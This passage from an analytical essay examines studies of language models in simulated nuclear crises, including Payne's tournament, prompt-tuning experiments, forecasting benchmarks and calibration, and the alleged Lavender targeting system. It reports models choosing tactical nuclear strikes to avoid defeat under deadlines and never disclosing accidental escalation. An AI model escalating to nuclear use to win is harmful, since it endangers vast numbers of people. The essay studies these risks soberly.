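Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its copy, so 7% is a single appearance.

The most widely quoted result is that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. This figure covers every move numbered 450 or above. Two of those moves, 850 and 950, are threats against the enemy's homeland, so the count could include a player that threatened a city without firing anything.

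A share of games is also a poor measure of how often a model made such a choice. In Payne's appendix, 28 of the tournament's roughly 650 choices were moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices. The per-game figure still matters because one nuclear strike is enough for a catastrophe, but it does not mean that the models chose to use nuclear weapons on most turns.

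No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. When models de-escalated, they reduced violence without making concessions.

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules penalized concessions. A player that moved lower than its opponent generally lost territory, and several scenarios included warnings that a player who backed down would lose its allies or invite new challenges. Refusing to concede may therefore have been good play. The result would be more worrying if the models also refused to concede in a game where conceding could bring a benefit,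 such as a mutual withdrawal.

### Behaviour under a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the player holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against rivals but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It made a move of 450 or more in 17% of its open-ended appearances and in every game with a deadline.

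In one game, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. In its reasoning, it wrote that although nuclear use was extremely dangerous, "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

Claude Sonnet 4's results changed in the opposite direction. It won all six open-ended games against rivals but only two of six with a deadline. In several of the losses to GPT-5.2, Claude had relied on that model's earlier restraint to predict its next moves.

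The deadline may not have caused all of this. Payne attached deadlines to particular scenarios, and these also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime or an expected nuclear attack. In the first-strike scenario, players read that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two.

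This objection does not change the practical lesson for an armed force choosing a model. If A tested its model only in slow, open-ended exercises and found it cautious, A would have little reason to expect the same caution in a crisis with an ultimatum.

The choice of opponent mattered too. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went above 125. GPT-5.2's game against Claude in the same scenario reached 575, and Claude's game against Gemini reached 850 and ended after 16 turns. These results are some of the best evidence in the study that an outcome can depend on the pairing, although they rest on one game per pair.

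### What a model chose and what happened

Payne also included accidents. When a player chose a move of 125 or more, the program could replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Only the player whose move had changed learned of the accident, so its opponent had no sign that the more severe move was unintended.

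The accidents could only make a crisis worse, and none stopped an order from arriving or a missile from launching. They were also likely in any long game. Each nuclear-level move carried a 10% chance of an accident, so a player that made seven such moves had about a 52% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). In the tournament, accidents occurred on 46 turns and in 18 of the 21 games.

Players reached full nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the program turned both into all-out attacks. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

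The 14% for GPT-5.2 in the table is therefore how often full nuclear war occurred, even though the model never chose it. The model was still not restrained, since a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes is itself an extreme choice. But someone who wanted to fix the model would need to distinguish its choices from the outcomes, because retraining it would not remove the accidents.

Accidental and deliberate escalation are easy to confuse. Payne states in the main text that accidents caused both cases, yet writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. Payne had a log of every decision. Investigators of a real crisis would probably have less complete records, and they would be working with two governments that each had reasons to blame the other.

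In the standoff, suppose A's model recommends four extra patrols and A's commander approves them, but a garbled order sends out seven. B's sensors detect seven ships, and B's model recommends a response that would be reasonable if A had meant to send seven. A's records would show a modest recommendation and B's a proportionate reply, and neither set would explain why the fleets are now so close. To work that out, an investigator would need A's recommendation, the order as the ships received it, and what B's sensors detected.

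A might repair the damage with one phone call telling B that it had meant to send four. No player in Payne's games ever revealed an accident, although the prompts invited them to consider it and they could make public statements. Some tried to gain an advantage from looking reckless. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

### How much the set-up matters

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether escalation is a fixed trait of language models or varies with small changes to the set-up. They reran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because its developer had done little to train it against harmful answers. With ordinary settings, its mean escalation score was 6.37.

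They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 lowered the score to 3.96, and reducing it to 0.01 lowered the score to 3.33. They then restored the original temperature and changed the prompt. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting lowered the score to 2.76, while asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unintended reactions resulted in a score of 4.61. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, so asking the model to think about the problem seems to have helped more than giving it information.

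Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support a narrower claim, that reports of a model's tendency to escalate should include its settings. They tested one small model, with ten runs for each setting. A low temperature makes a model stick more closely to its most probable answers, so it reduces escalation only if those answers are less escalatory. The crises still escalated with the best prompt, although it lowered the average escalation score on the last day from 11.1 to 6.5.

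The experiment also calmed all eight countries at once. In the standoff, A can rewrite only its own model's prompt, and a spiral depends on how strongly both sides respond. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. This matters because restraint may lead to defeat. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was more restrained and lost every time it faced another model. If A's officers saw such results in an exercise, they might well delete the calming prompt.

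League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that AI players' goals could make a large difference to how far they escalated. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own agendas and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without any demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

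This suggests that the goal caused the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Unlike Payne's game, theirs left goals open and allowed free moves, so they do not know which difference kept the first two versions peaceful. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, changing one of these features at a time. This would be cheap compared with most defence research, and researchers would probably learn more from it than from another tournament with a new set of models.

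The explanation based on goals would not be very reassuring even if it were correct, because armed forces do not usually let their planning software set its own agenda. A's navy would presumably tell its system to protect A's claim to the disputed waters, which is much closer to Red's instruction in the third version than to the open agenda in the first.

A rival explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public text would learn the threats without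 the doubts. Rivera and colleagues had already suggested a similar bias in the academic literature and said someone should test it.

Researchers also disagree about how RLHF affects escalation. Payne hypothesizes that it made GPT-5.2 restrained and that enough pressure could overcome the restraint. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with nearly the opposite idea, that RLHF produces escalation. The high rate of nuclear attacks by GPT-4-Base in Rivera's study fits Payne's hypothesis better, since that model had no RLHF, but it was also worse at following instructions, so its choices may partly reflect confusion.

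These explanations can all be true. A model may have learned mostly coercive strategies from its training data, later training may suppress them in ordinary conversation, and a goal or deadline may trigger them.

### Eight models and 380,000 answers

The largest recent study of language models and nuclear decisions, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used written scenarios instead of a game. Its 151 scenarios, with variations in the country in charge and some of the wording, gave 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from Chinese developers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model recommended one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

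Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats appeared in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's. It almost never recommended nuclear use in this study, but it passed 450 in every game with a deadline in Payne's. Part of the difference arises because a game involves many decisions. A player that uses a nuclear weapon in 2% of its decisions has about a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 decisions (1 − 0.98²⁰). Payne's count also includes some threats. The remaining difference may come from the deadlines, the scoring or the opponent's behaviour, which are all absent from a single question. A low rate on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a model will be safe in a long exchange.

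The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If A's system is built on such a model, two analysts who ask it the same question may bring their commander opposite advice. Consistency alone would not be enough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the most consistent answers on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

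Which country the models advised mattered more than the wording. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this a bias, because states differ in their nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. The finding also suggests that two rivals licensing the same model could receive quite different advice, shaped by what the model has learned about each country, which complicates the worry that both would receive the same bad advice.

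The format did not let the models ask for more information, send a private message or make an offer with conditions. When the researchers repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "none of the above" as an additional option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The study also had no human baseline, so it cannot show whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often or answered more consistently.

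### People against a model

Games between people and a model are closer to how armed forces might first encounter an opponent's AI. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes one that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced ChatGPT, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and it lasted five turns, or about a day of simulated time.

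The model kept up the pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This split the NATO players into those who wanted to continue and those who feared losing the public argument. Some also said the speed of the model's replies put them under constant pressure.

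The model playing Russia never made a direct nuclear threat. Its prompt included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, and Wolfe names this penalty as a likely reason for the model's caution. Experts on Russia found its behaviour more measured than the Kremlin's. Some participants also thought that it increased the pressure whatever NATO did, which would mean that the two sides interacted less than it appears from the record of moves.

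This was a single game with an older model, run to test whether ChatGPT could play a believable opponent. NATO's side had no AI adviser. The arrangement in the standoff, where each side has a person and a model, remains largely untested in these studies.

### Whether games among models are wargames

Panda and Reddie object to calling games without people wargames. In their view, a wargame studies human judgement under pressure, and its most valuable product is often the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they noticed and why they acted as they did. A game among models provides data about models, and they consider it a category error to treat those data as evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne calls this kind of research "machine psychology", which is partly consistent with their view.

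League and Dawson agree that such games reveal little about human decisions. But they want to widen the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, because they expect teams of people and AI to make more of the decisions in future. If a model helps to choose the next move, a wargame should also examine how it tends to behave.

League and Dawson have the better case where military systems interact, because the question there is how models behave. Panda and Reddie's objection still rules out the common inference from Payne's 95% that leaders who consult a chatbot would use nuclear weapons in 95% of crises, or in any particular share of them. People would decide whether to take the advice, and the games did not include them.

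League and Dawson warn that running one model a thousand times gives a precise measurement of that model in that game but cannot remove a bias that affects every run. They compare it to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. They saw a possible example in their own Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing history. A model trained on many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis might do the same in an invented nuclear standoff.

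### What the games can establish about deployed systems

A single run of a game can show that a behaviour is possible, such as that a model with a given prompt may choose a nuclear strike when it is about to lose. A buyer who had assumed otherwise would have to reconsider. With enough runs, researchers can also use a game to compare two versions of a system under the same conditions, as Elbaum and Panter did with their prompts.

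Simulated crises cannot establish the probability that a real crisis will escalate. That probability would depend on the goals, the available moves, the length of the crisis and the opponent, all of which the researchers chose in these studies. Researchers also cannot check the results against a real nuclear war between two states, because there has never been one.

The models in these studies also differ from the systems that armed forces use. Jensen and colleagues note that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version and needs separate testing. None of the studies tested Maven or any other fielded system, and they provide very little evidence about software that is not a language model, such as a program that estimates readiness from radar tracks. The results also become outdated quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the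 tested models soon, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time to repeat a tournament.

A could still learn something before a crisis. It could connect its actual system to a simulated sea, have its own commanders approve or refuse the recommendations, and have different stand-ins play B, some cautious, some aggressive and some prone to misreading A's moves. A could repeat each game with and without accidents, and record separately what the system recommended, what the commander ordered and what the ships did. A could then see whether its readiness keeps climbing against some kinds of opponent, which kinds those are, and whether its commanders notice in time. But A would need evidence from outside the games to judge which stand-in most resembles the real B.

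## What a model's statistics can show about a crisis

Suppose A's model raises an alarm that B is preparing to attack, and the engineers have told A's commander that the model is 99% accurate. On ordinary assumptions, the chance that B is preparing an attack is about 9%, though a tired commander might conclude that it is 99%.

### Statistics that sound alike

Accuracy is the share of all days on which the model gives the right answer. When attacks are rare, a useless model can be very accurate. If B makes real attack preparations on one day in 1,000, a program that never raises an alarm is right on 99.9% of days and is more accurate than A's model.

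The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more informative. The detection rate is the share of days with real preparations on which the model raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet days on which it raises one. Moving the threshold, the score at which the model raises an alarm, usually improves one rate and worsens the other. A high detection rate therefore means little on its own, since a model that raises an alarm every day also has a perfect detection rate.

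A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to a single answer, such as 0.93 beside the word "frigate". The score may reflect only how closely the input resembles the examples the model learned from, even though it looks like a probability. To treat it as a probability, A needs to know that the model is calibrated, meaning that the event happens on about 70% of the days to which the model gives a 70% chance. Establishing this requires a long record of outcomes.

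A forecast of how the whole crisis will end, such as a 15% chance of war, is harder to check than any of these. The outcome depends on decisions the two governments haven't made yet, including what A will do after seeing the forecast.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose A's model has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and B prepares an attack on one day in 1,000. This last figure is the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs, whether or not there is an alarm. In 100,000 days, B prepares an attack on 100, and the model raises an alarm on 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 99,900 days, or 999 days. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%.

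The commander might sensibly wait for a second alarm, from another sensor or from the same model the next morning. How much waiting helps depends on how often a second alarm follows a false first one.

| | Days | First alarm | Second alarm, if errors are independent | Second alarm, if half of false alarms repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is preparing | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| B is not preparing | 99,900 | 999 | 10 | 500 |
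| Chance that B is preparing | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 16% |

If the errors are independent, only 1% of the 999 false alarms repeat, and two alarms together are strong evidence. The second alarm is 99 times as common when B is preparing an attack as when it is not, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. If half of the false alarms repeat, the second alarm is only about twice as common when B is preparing one, so it roughly doubles the odds.

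In the standoff, A has good reasons to expect one false alarm to be followed by another. If A responds to a false alarm with extra patrols, B may recall its crews, and the next morning's satellite images will show activity at the docks that A itself caused. Two sensors may also share a flaw, such as a radar fault that affects both or training images that the same contractor mislabelled. A commander who hears two alarms should therefore ask how often a second alarm would follow a false one. The figure of one half is invented, and A would find it hard to measure the real figure because it depends on how B reacts.

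The base rate of one day in 1,000 is a peacetime figure. B is more likely to be preparing an attack in a crisis, and if the base rate is one day in 50, a single alarm means a 67% chance that it is. But the higher base rate has to rest on evidence other than the model's alarms. If A's officers raised it because the model has been sounding alarms all week, they are counting the same evidence twice.

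Even though an alarm means only a 9% chance that B is preparing an attack, it is still informative, because it raises that chance ninetyfold. The absence of an alarm is even more informative, since with these rates it lowers the chance to about one in 99,000. In this example, the absence of an alarm is a much more reliable sign that B is not preparing an attack than an alarm is that B is preparing one.

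### Whether a stated probability can be trusted

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, measures calibration by the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. It notes that a small gap does not guarantee good forecasts. In the standoff, a program that printed "0.1%" every morning would be almost perfectly calibrated without ever warning anyone.

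Language models have often done badly on this measure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several models on 300 prediction-market questions and found average gaps of 12 to 39.5 percentage points. Of the events in question, 40% happened, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast of 40%, by a small margin. The worst calibrated model was a version of GPT-5.2 that reasoned at length before answering. It was about as accurate as the others, so the extra reasoning seems to have raised its confidence without improving its accuracy.

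Engineers can often correct a badly calibrated model's probabilities. If events that it rated at 90% happened only 70% of the time, they can make the program show 70% instead. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which tested models that classify conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon, calls this step mandatory because the raw probabilities are misleading. The correction reduced the models' error by an average of 27% in Cameroon and 17% in Nigeria, and a different model was the most reliable in each country. A correction that A worked out from one rival's behaviour may therefore not suit another. A also needs past cases with known outcomes to make the correction, and its record with B contains years of quiet days but probably very few attacks.

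### Forecasting a war as it happens

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran the test closest to a real crisis. They chose 11 moments from the start of the 2026 war with Iran, gave five language models only the news published before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. None of the models could have learned the answers in training. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would score 1 and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

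The models averaged 0.72. They did better on economic effects (0.79) than on the widening of the war or on political signals (0.67 each), the subjects closest to the standoff. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models' answers correctly indicated that war was near, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discounted the talks and scored highest, at 0.81. On 3 March, when nine countries were involved, the same model scored 0.35, worse than answering 50% every time. Each score rests on only three questions, so neither is a good guide to the model's skill. But a commander who trusted Claude on 3 March because of its success on 27 February would have received poor forecasts.

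Li and colleagues call their measure "calibration consistency", although it can reward exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive models may look better than they are, and they treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning.

Specialised forecasting systems, which combine language models with searches and extra data, now do much better on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The objection is correct, though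 the company has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. Dominus (2026) also found, in *The Copier Line*, that none of the 527 entrants clearly beat the prediction-market prices they were given with many of the test's questions. A's commander may have no such price to start from for questions about B's secret orders.

A more serious limitation in a crisis is that forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions of whether something will happen, while A's commander needs to know what B will do if A sends four more ships, and whether B would have done it anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best people. A model that wins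 a forecasting tournament could therefore still give poor advice on A's next move.

### How the opponent changes the numbers

A model's test statistics describe how it performed under the conditions of the test. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI is often brittle, meaning that its performance can fall sharply in conditions outside its training data, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. A targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. If engineers keep tuning a system until it does well on one exercise range, it may also do worse in places that its training covered but where nobody tested it. The paper also notes that no binding standards govern how states validate military AI.

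Outdated data can have the same effect. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that outdated data probably led to the strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people. A model that had passed every test on current data could still have produced that target.

In the standoff, the unfamiliar condition is B's AI system, which A cannot include in its tests. B may also replace that system, and if B updates its software as quickly as the Pentagon intends to, A's test results could be out of date within weeks.

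A further problem is that forecasts can change what they forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast alters economic activity and so undermines itself. Most machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the process that produces the data. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2020 and called the result performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a repeating cycle: engineers fit a model to data, its predictions change people's behaviour, and the new behaviour produces different data.

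A forecast can cause or prevent the event it predicts, and A's records would be misleading in both cases. Suppose the model raises a false alarm, A sends out its fleet, and B starts preparing an attack because it feels threatened. The alarm will look correct in A's records. If instead B was already preparing to attack and gave up when it saw A's fleet, the alarm will look like an error because no attack followed. If A's engineers then adjusted the model to fit these records, they would reward the alarm that caused the danger and penalise the one that prevented an attack.

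Calibration does not solve this problem. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, Herbert Simon and two other economists replied to Morgenstern that a forecast can match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose B would attack in 2% of crises if A's model always reported no danger. For each percentage point the model adds to its estimate, A deploys more forces, which raises the chance of an attack by 0.8 points. An estimate of 10% will then match the actual attack rate, because 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. Regular retraining would also bring the estimate to 10%. An estimate of 2% would produce attacks in 3.6% of crises, a retrained estimate of 3.6% would produce them in about 4.9%, and so on up to 10%.

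At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, so an inspector who only compared A's forecasts with what happened would find nothing wrong, even though an attack is five times as likely as it would have been if the model had reported no danger. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that forecasters can always find predictions that influence events and remain calibrated, but that those predictions are not always desirable.

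B may also influence A's model on purpose. If B learns that the model relies heavily on fuel trucks, it can move fuel at night before a real attack, or park empty trucks at an airfield as a bluff. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats such manipulation, in which someone changes an input just enough to alter the answer, as another form of performative prediction. The 99% detection rate came from a time when B had no reason to hide its trucks from that model.

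### What a clean test record allows

If A runs 300 simulated crises and sees no unwanted escalation, the true rate may still be about 1%. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no escalation in 300 independent runs. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is because the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials at rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5%, the usual cut-off, when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

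A would need 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. Computers make this practical, but the limit holds only for the simulated opponents, however many runs there are. The runs must also be independent, because 300 repetitions of one scenario against one simulated opponent may provide little more evidence than a single test.

Crises between great powers are too rare for the historical record to fill the gap. Suppose historians agreed on 20 comparable crises, none of which led to war. That record would still be compatible with a war rate of up to about 14%. If one forecaster had given each crisis a 1% chance of war and another 5%, the probability of 20 peaceful outcomes would be 82% under the first forecast and 36% under the second. The record would favour the first forecaster, but only by a factor of about two. Historians would probably also disagree about which crises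 belong on the list, and about whether A can learn much about the next crisis from one that happened before the age of AI.

### Lavender: acting on an error rate

The best-documented claim that an armed force acted on a model's error rate comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people it selected by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

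One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

The Israeli military denies this account. In a statement published by The Guardian (*Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database*, 2024), it said that it uses no AI system to identify or predict who is a militant, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites some evidence against the first claim. In a 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that finds "new terrorists" by their resemblance to known suspects. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on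 the same technology, but it could not document when or where the military used such tools. The 10% error rate and the 20-second checks come from anonymous testimony.

If the testimony is accurate, the size of the sample was not the main problem, since a result of 90% from 300 cases has a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. The 10% is also more useful than a false-alarm rate, because it is the share of marked people whom the system marked wrongly. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Since Gaza had some 2.3 million residents, someone could also correctly describe the same result as a false-alarm rate of under 0.2%, which sounds much safer.

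The 10% figure applied only under the conditions of the check. One officer said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. The earlier sample could not show how many of those people were militants. The sources also said that the definition of a Hamas operative varied and that the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used a similarly broad definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

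The war may have changed the data too. A book by Unit 8200's commander, which describes a similar system without naming Lavender, lists frequent changes of phone or address as signs that someone is a militant. People who flee bombing also change their address, and one source said Palestinians changed phones constantly during the war. If Lavender used these signs, the campaign could have made civilians look more suspicious. This would be performative prediction without an opposing AI system.

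### Why statistics are still worth having

The alternative to a flawed statistic is often an officer's intuition, which may be worse. One officer who had used Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An angry soldier's error rate might well be above 10%, but nobody had measured it. In Keating's article, Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former intelligence officer, says that long before AI, bad analysts were failing to tell others how uncertain their information was, although she thinks AI makes false confidence easier.

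People can at least measure how wrong a numerical forecast was. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that keeping score makes it easier to identify people who only sound convincing. Developers can also give an AI forecaster old data without the later outcome, change its instructions and run the same question again. A general who remembers how a crisis ended can't be retested this way. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a regular forecasting tournament, for the first time, so this kind of practice seems to produce skill.

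A could apply the same discipline to small events that happen often. Its model could predict each evening how many of B's ships will be at sea the next day, and A would have hundreds of results within a year. Bad predictions would be a strong reason to doubt that the model can predict war, though good ones would not prove that it can.

A could measure how often its own reactions cause a second alarm. In peacetime, it could raise its readiness by one small step after some minor alarms, chosen at random, and leave it unchanged after the rest. If second alarms were much more common when A had reacted, this would show that A was causing some of them. A would have to keep other sensors running in case one of the alarms was real, and B might react more strongly in a crisis than in peacetime. But A would then have an estimate of the figure that determines whether the chance of attack is 91% or 16%.

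## Legitimacy, and whether good statistics are enough for it

Suppose A has tested its model thoroughly, and over several years the model has misjudged B's intentions less often than A's best officers have. The model then recommends the highest readiness level, at which A's captains may fire on any ship that comes too close. Does the model's record give A's sailors, or B's, a reason to accept that decision?

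### Acceptance, the right to decide, legality and correctness

A decision is legitimate if those subject to it have such a reason, even if they disagree with it. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* uses the word similarly, to refer to whether political authority is justified. Social scientists often use it to refer to whether people in fact accept a decision. War on the Rocks is closer to this second sense when it says that legitimacy holds alliances together and keeps voters behind a military operation.

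Surveys can measure acceptance. In a 2021 Ipsos poll of 28 countries, 61% of adults opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll, and the question was about weapons rather than AI advice. In two survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to develop such weapons if other countries were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops.

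A government could therefore win acceptance by choosing what to tell people. If people in A support the model because it is "99% accurate", but have not been told that most of its alarms are false, they have not been given a good reason to accept its decisions.

Legality is separate from legitimacy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. In the article's hypothetical example, an army could lawfully kill an enemy commander who is in secret ceasefire talks, but the strike would almost certainly end the talks.

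A decision can also be correct without being legitimate. If one of A's captains ignores orders and sinks a B ship that really was about to attack, the captain judged the ship correctly but had no authority to sink it. Conversely, an elected government that weighs the evidence honestly and calls its fleet home has made a legitimate decision, even if B attacks the next day.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) separates three questions about any use of power: whether it serves the right ends, whether the powerful use it in the right way, and whether they are the right people to use it. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for the second question and calls the third "authority". The broader definition of legitimacy used here covers both. Error statistics mostly bear on the first question, whether power serves the right ends.

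### The argument from performance

The case for accepting the model's recommendation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People should accept a decision if its source makes fewer errors than any available alternative.
2. The statistics show that the system makes fewer errors than any available alternative.
3. Therefore, people should accept the system's decisions.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher examines a similar argument about government, identified by the political philosopher David Estlund. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at reaching them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone the right to command them. Danaher asks what happens if the superior decision-maker is an algorithm.

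The first premise is too simple. A stranger who would manage your savings better than you do is not entitled to your bank account. Joseph Raz's theory of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), supports a much better version. Raz argues that an authority normally has a legitimate claim on people if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a captain has reason to keep the ship off the rocks and a harbour pilot knows the channel, so the captain should follow the pilot's directions even when a course looks wrong.

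Raz adds that a directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not be added to them. Suppose A's model is wrong in 5% of decisions and A's commander in 15%. If the commander overrules the model whenever they disagree, the error rate is still 15%. The commander benefits from the model only by sometimes following recommendations that look wrong. Danaher cites a similar finding from chess, where top players could handicap human-computer teams by second-guessing the computer too often.

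Raz's theory gives a commander a respectable reason to follow a good model, but the model has authority only on questions where it performs better than the commander would. Skill at identifying ships gives it no authority on whether the disputed waters are worth a war. Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as choosing a spouse. Going to war may be another, at least for a democracy, since many constitutions reserve that decision for elected politicians even though they are rarely the best-informed people available.

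The theory also bases authority on the reasons of the person who obeys. A's commander has reason to protect A's fleet but B's sailors do not, so even a perfect adviser to A would have no authority over them.

### What counts as an error

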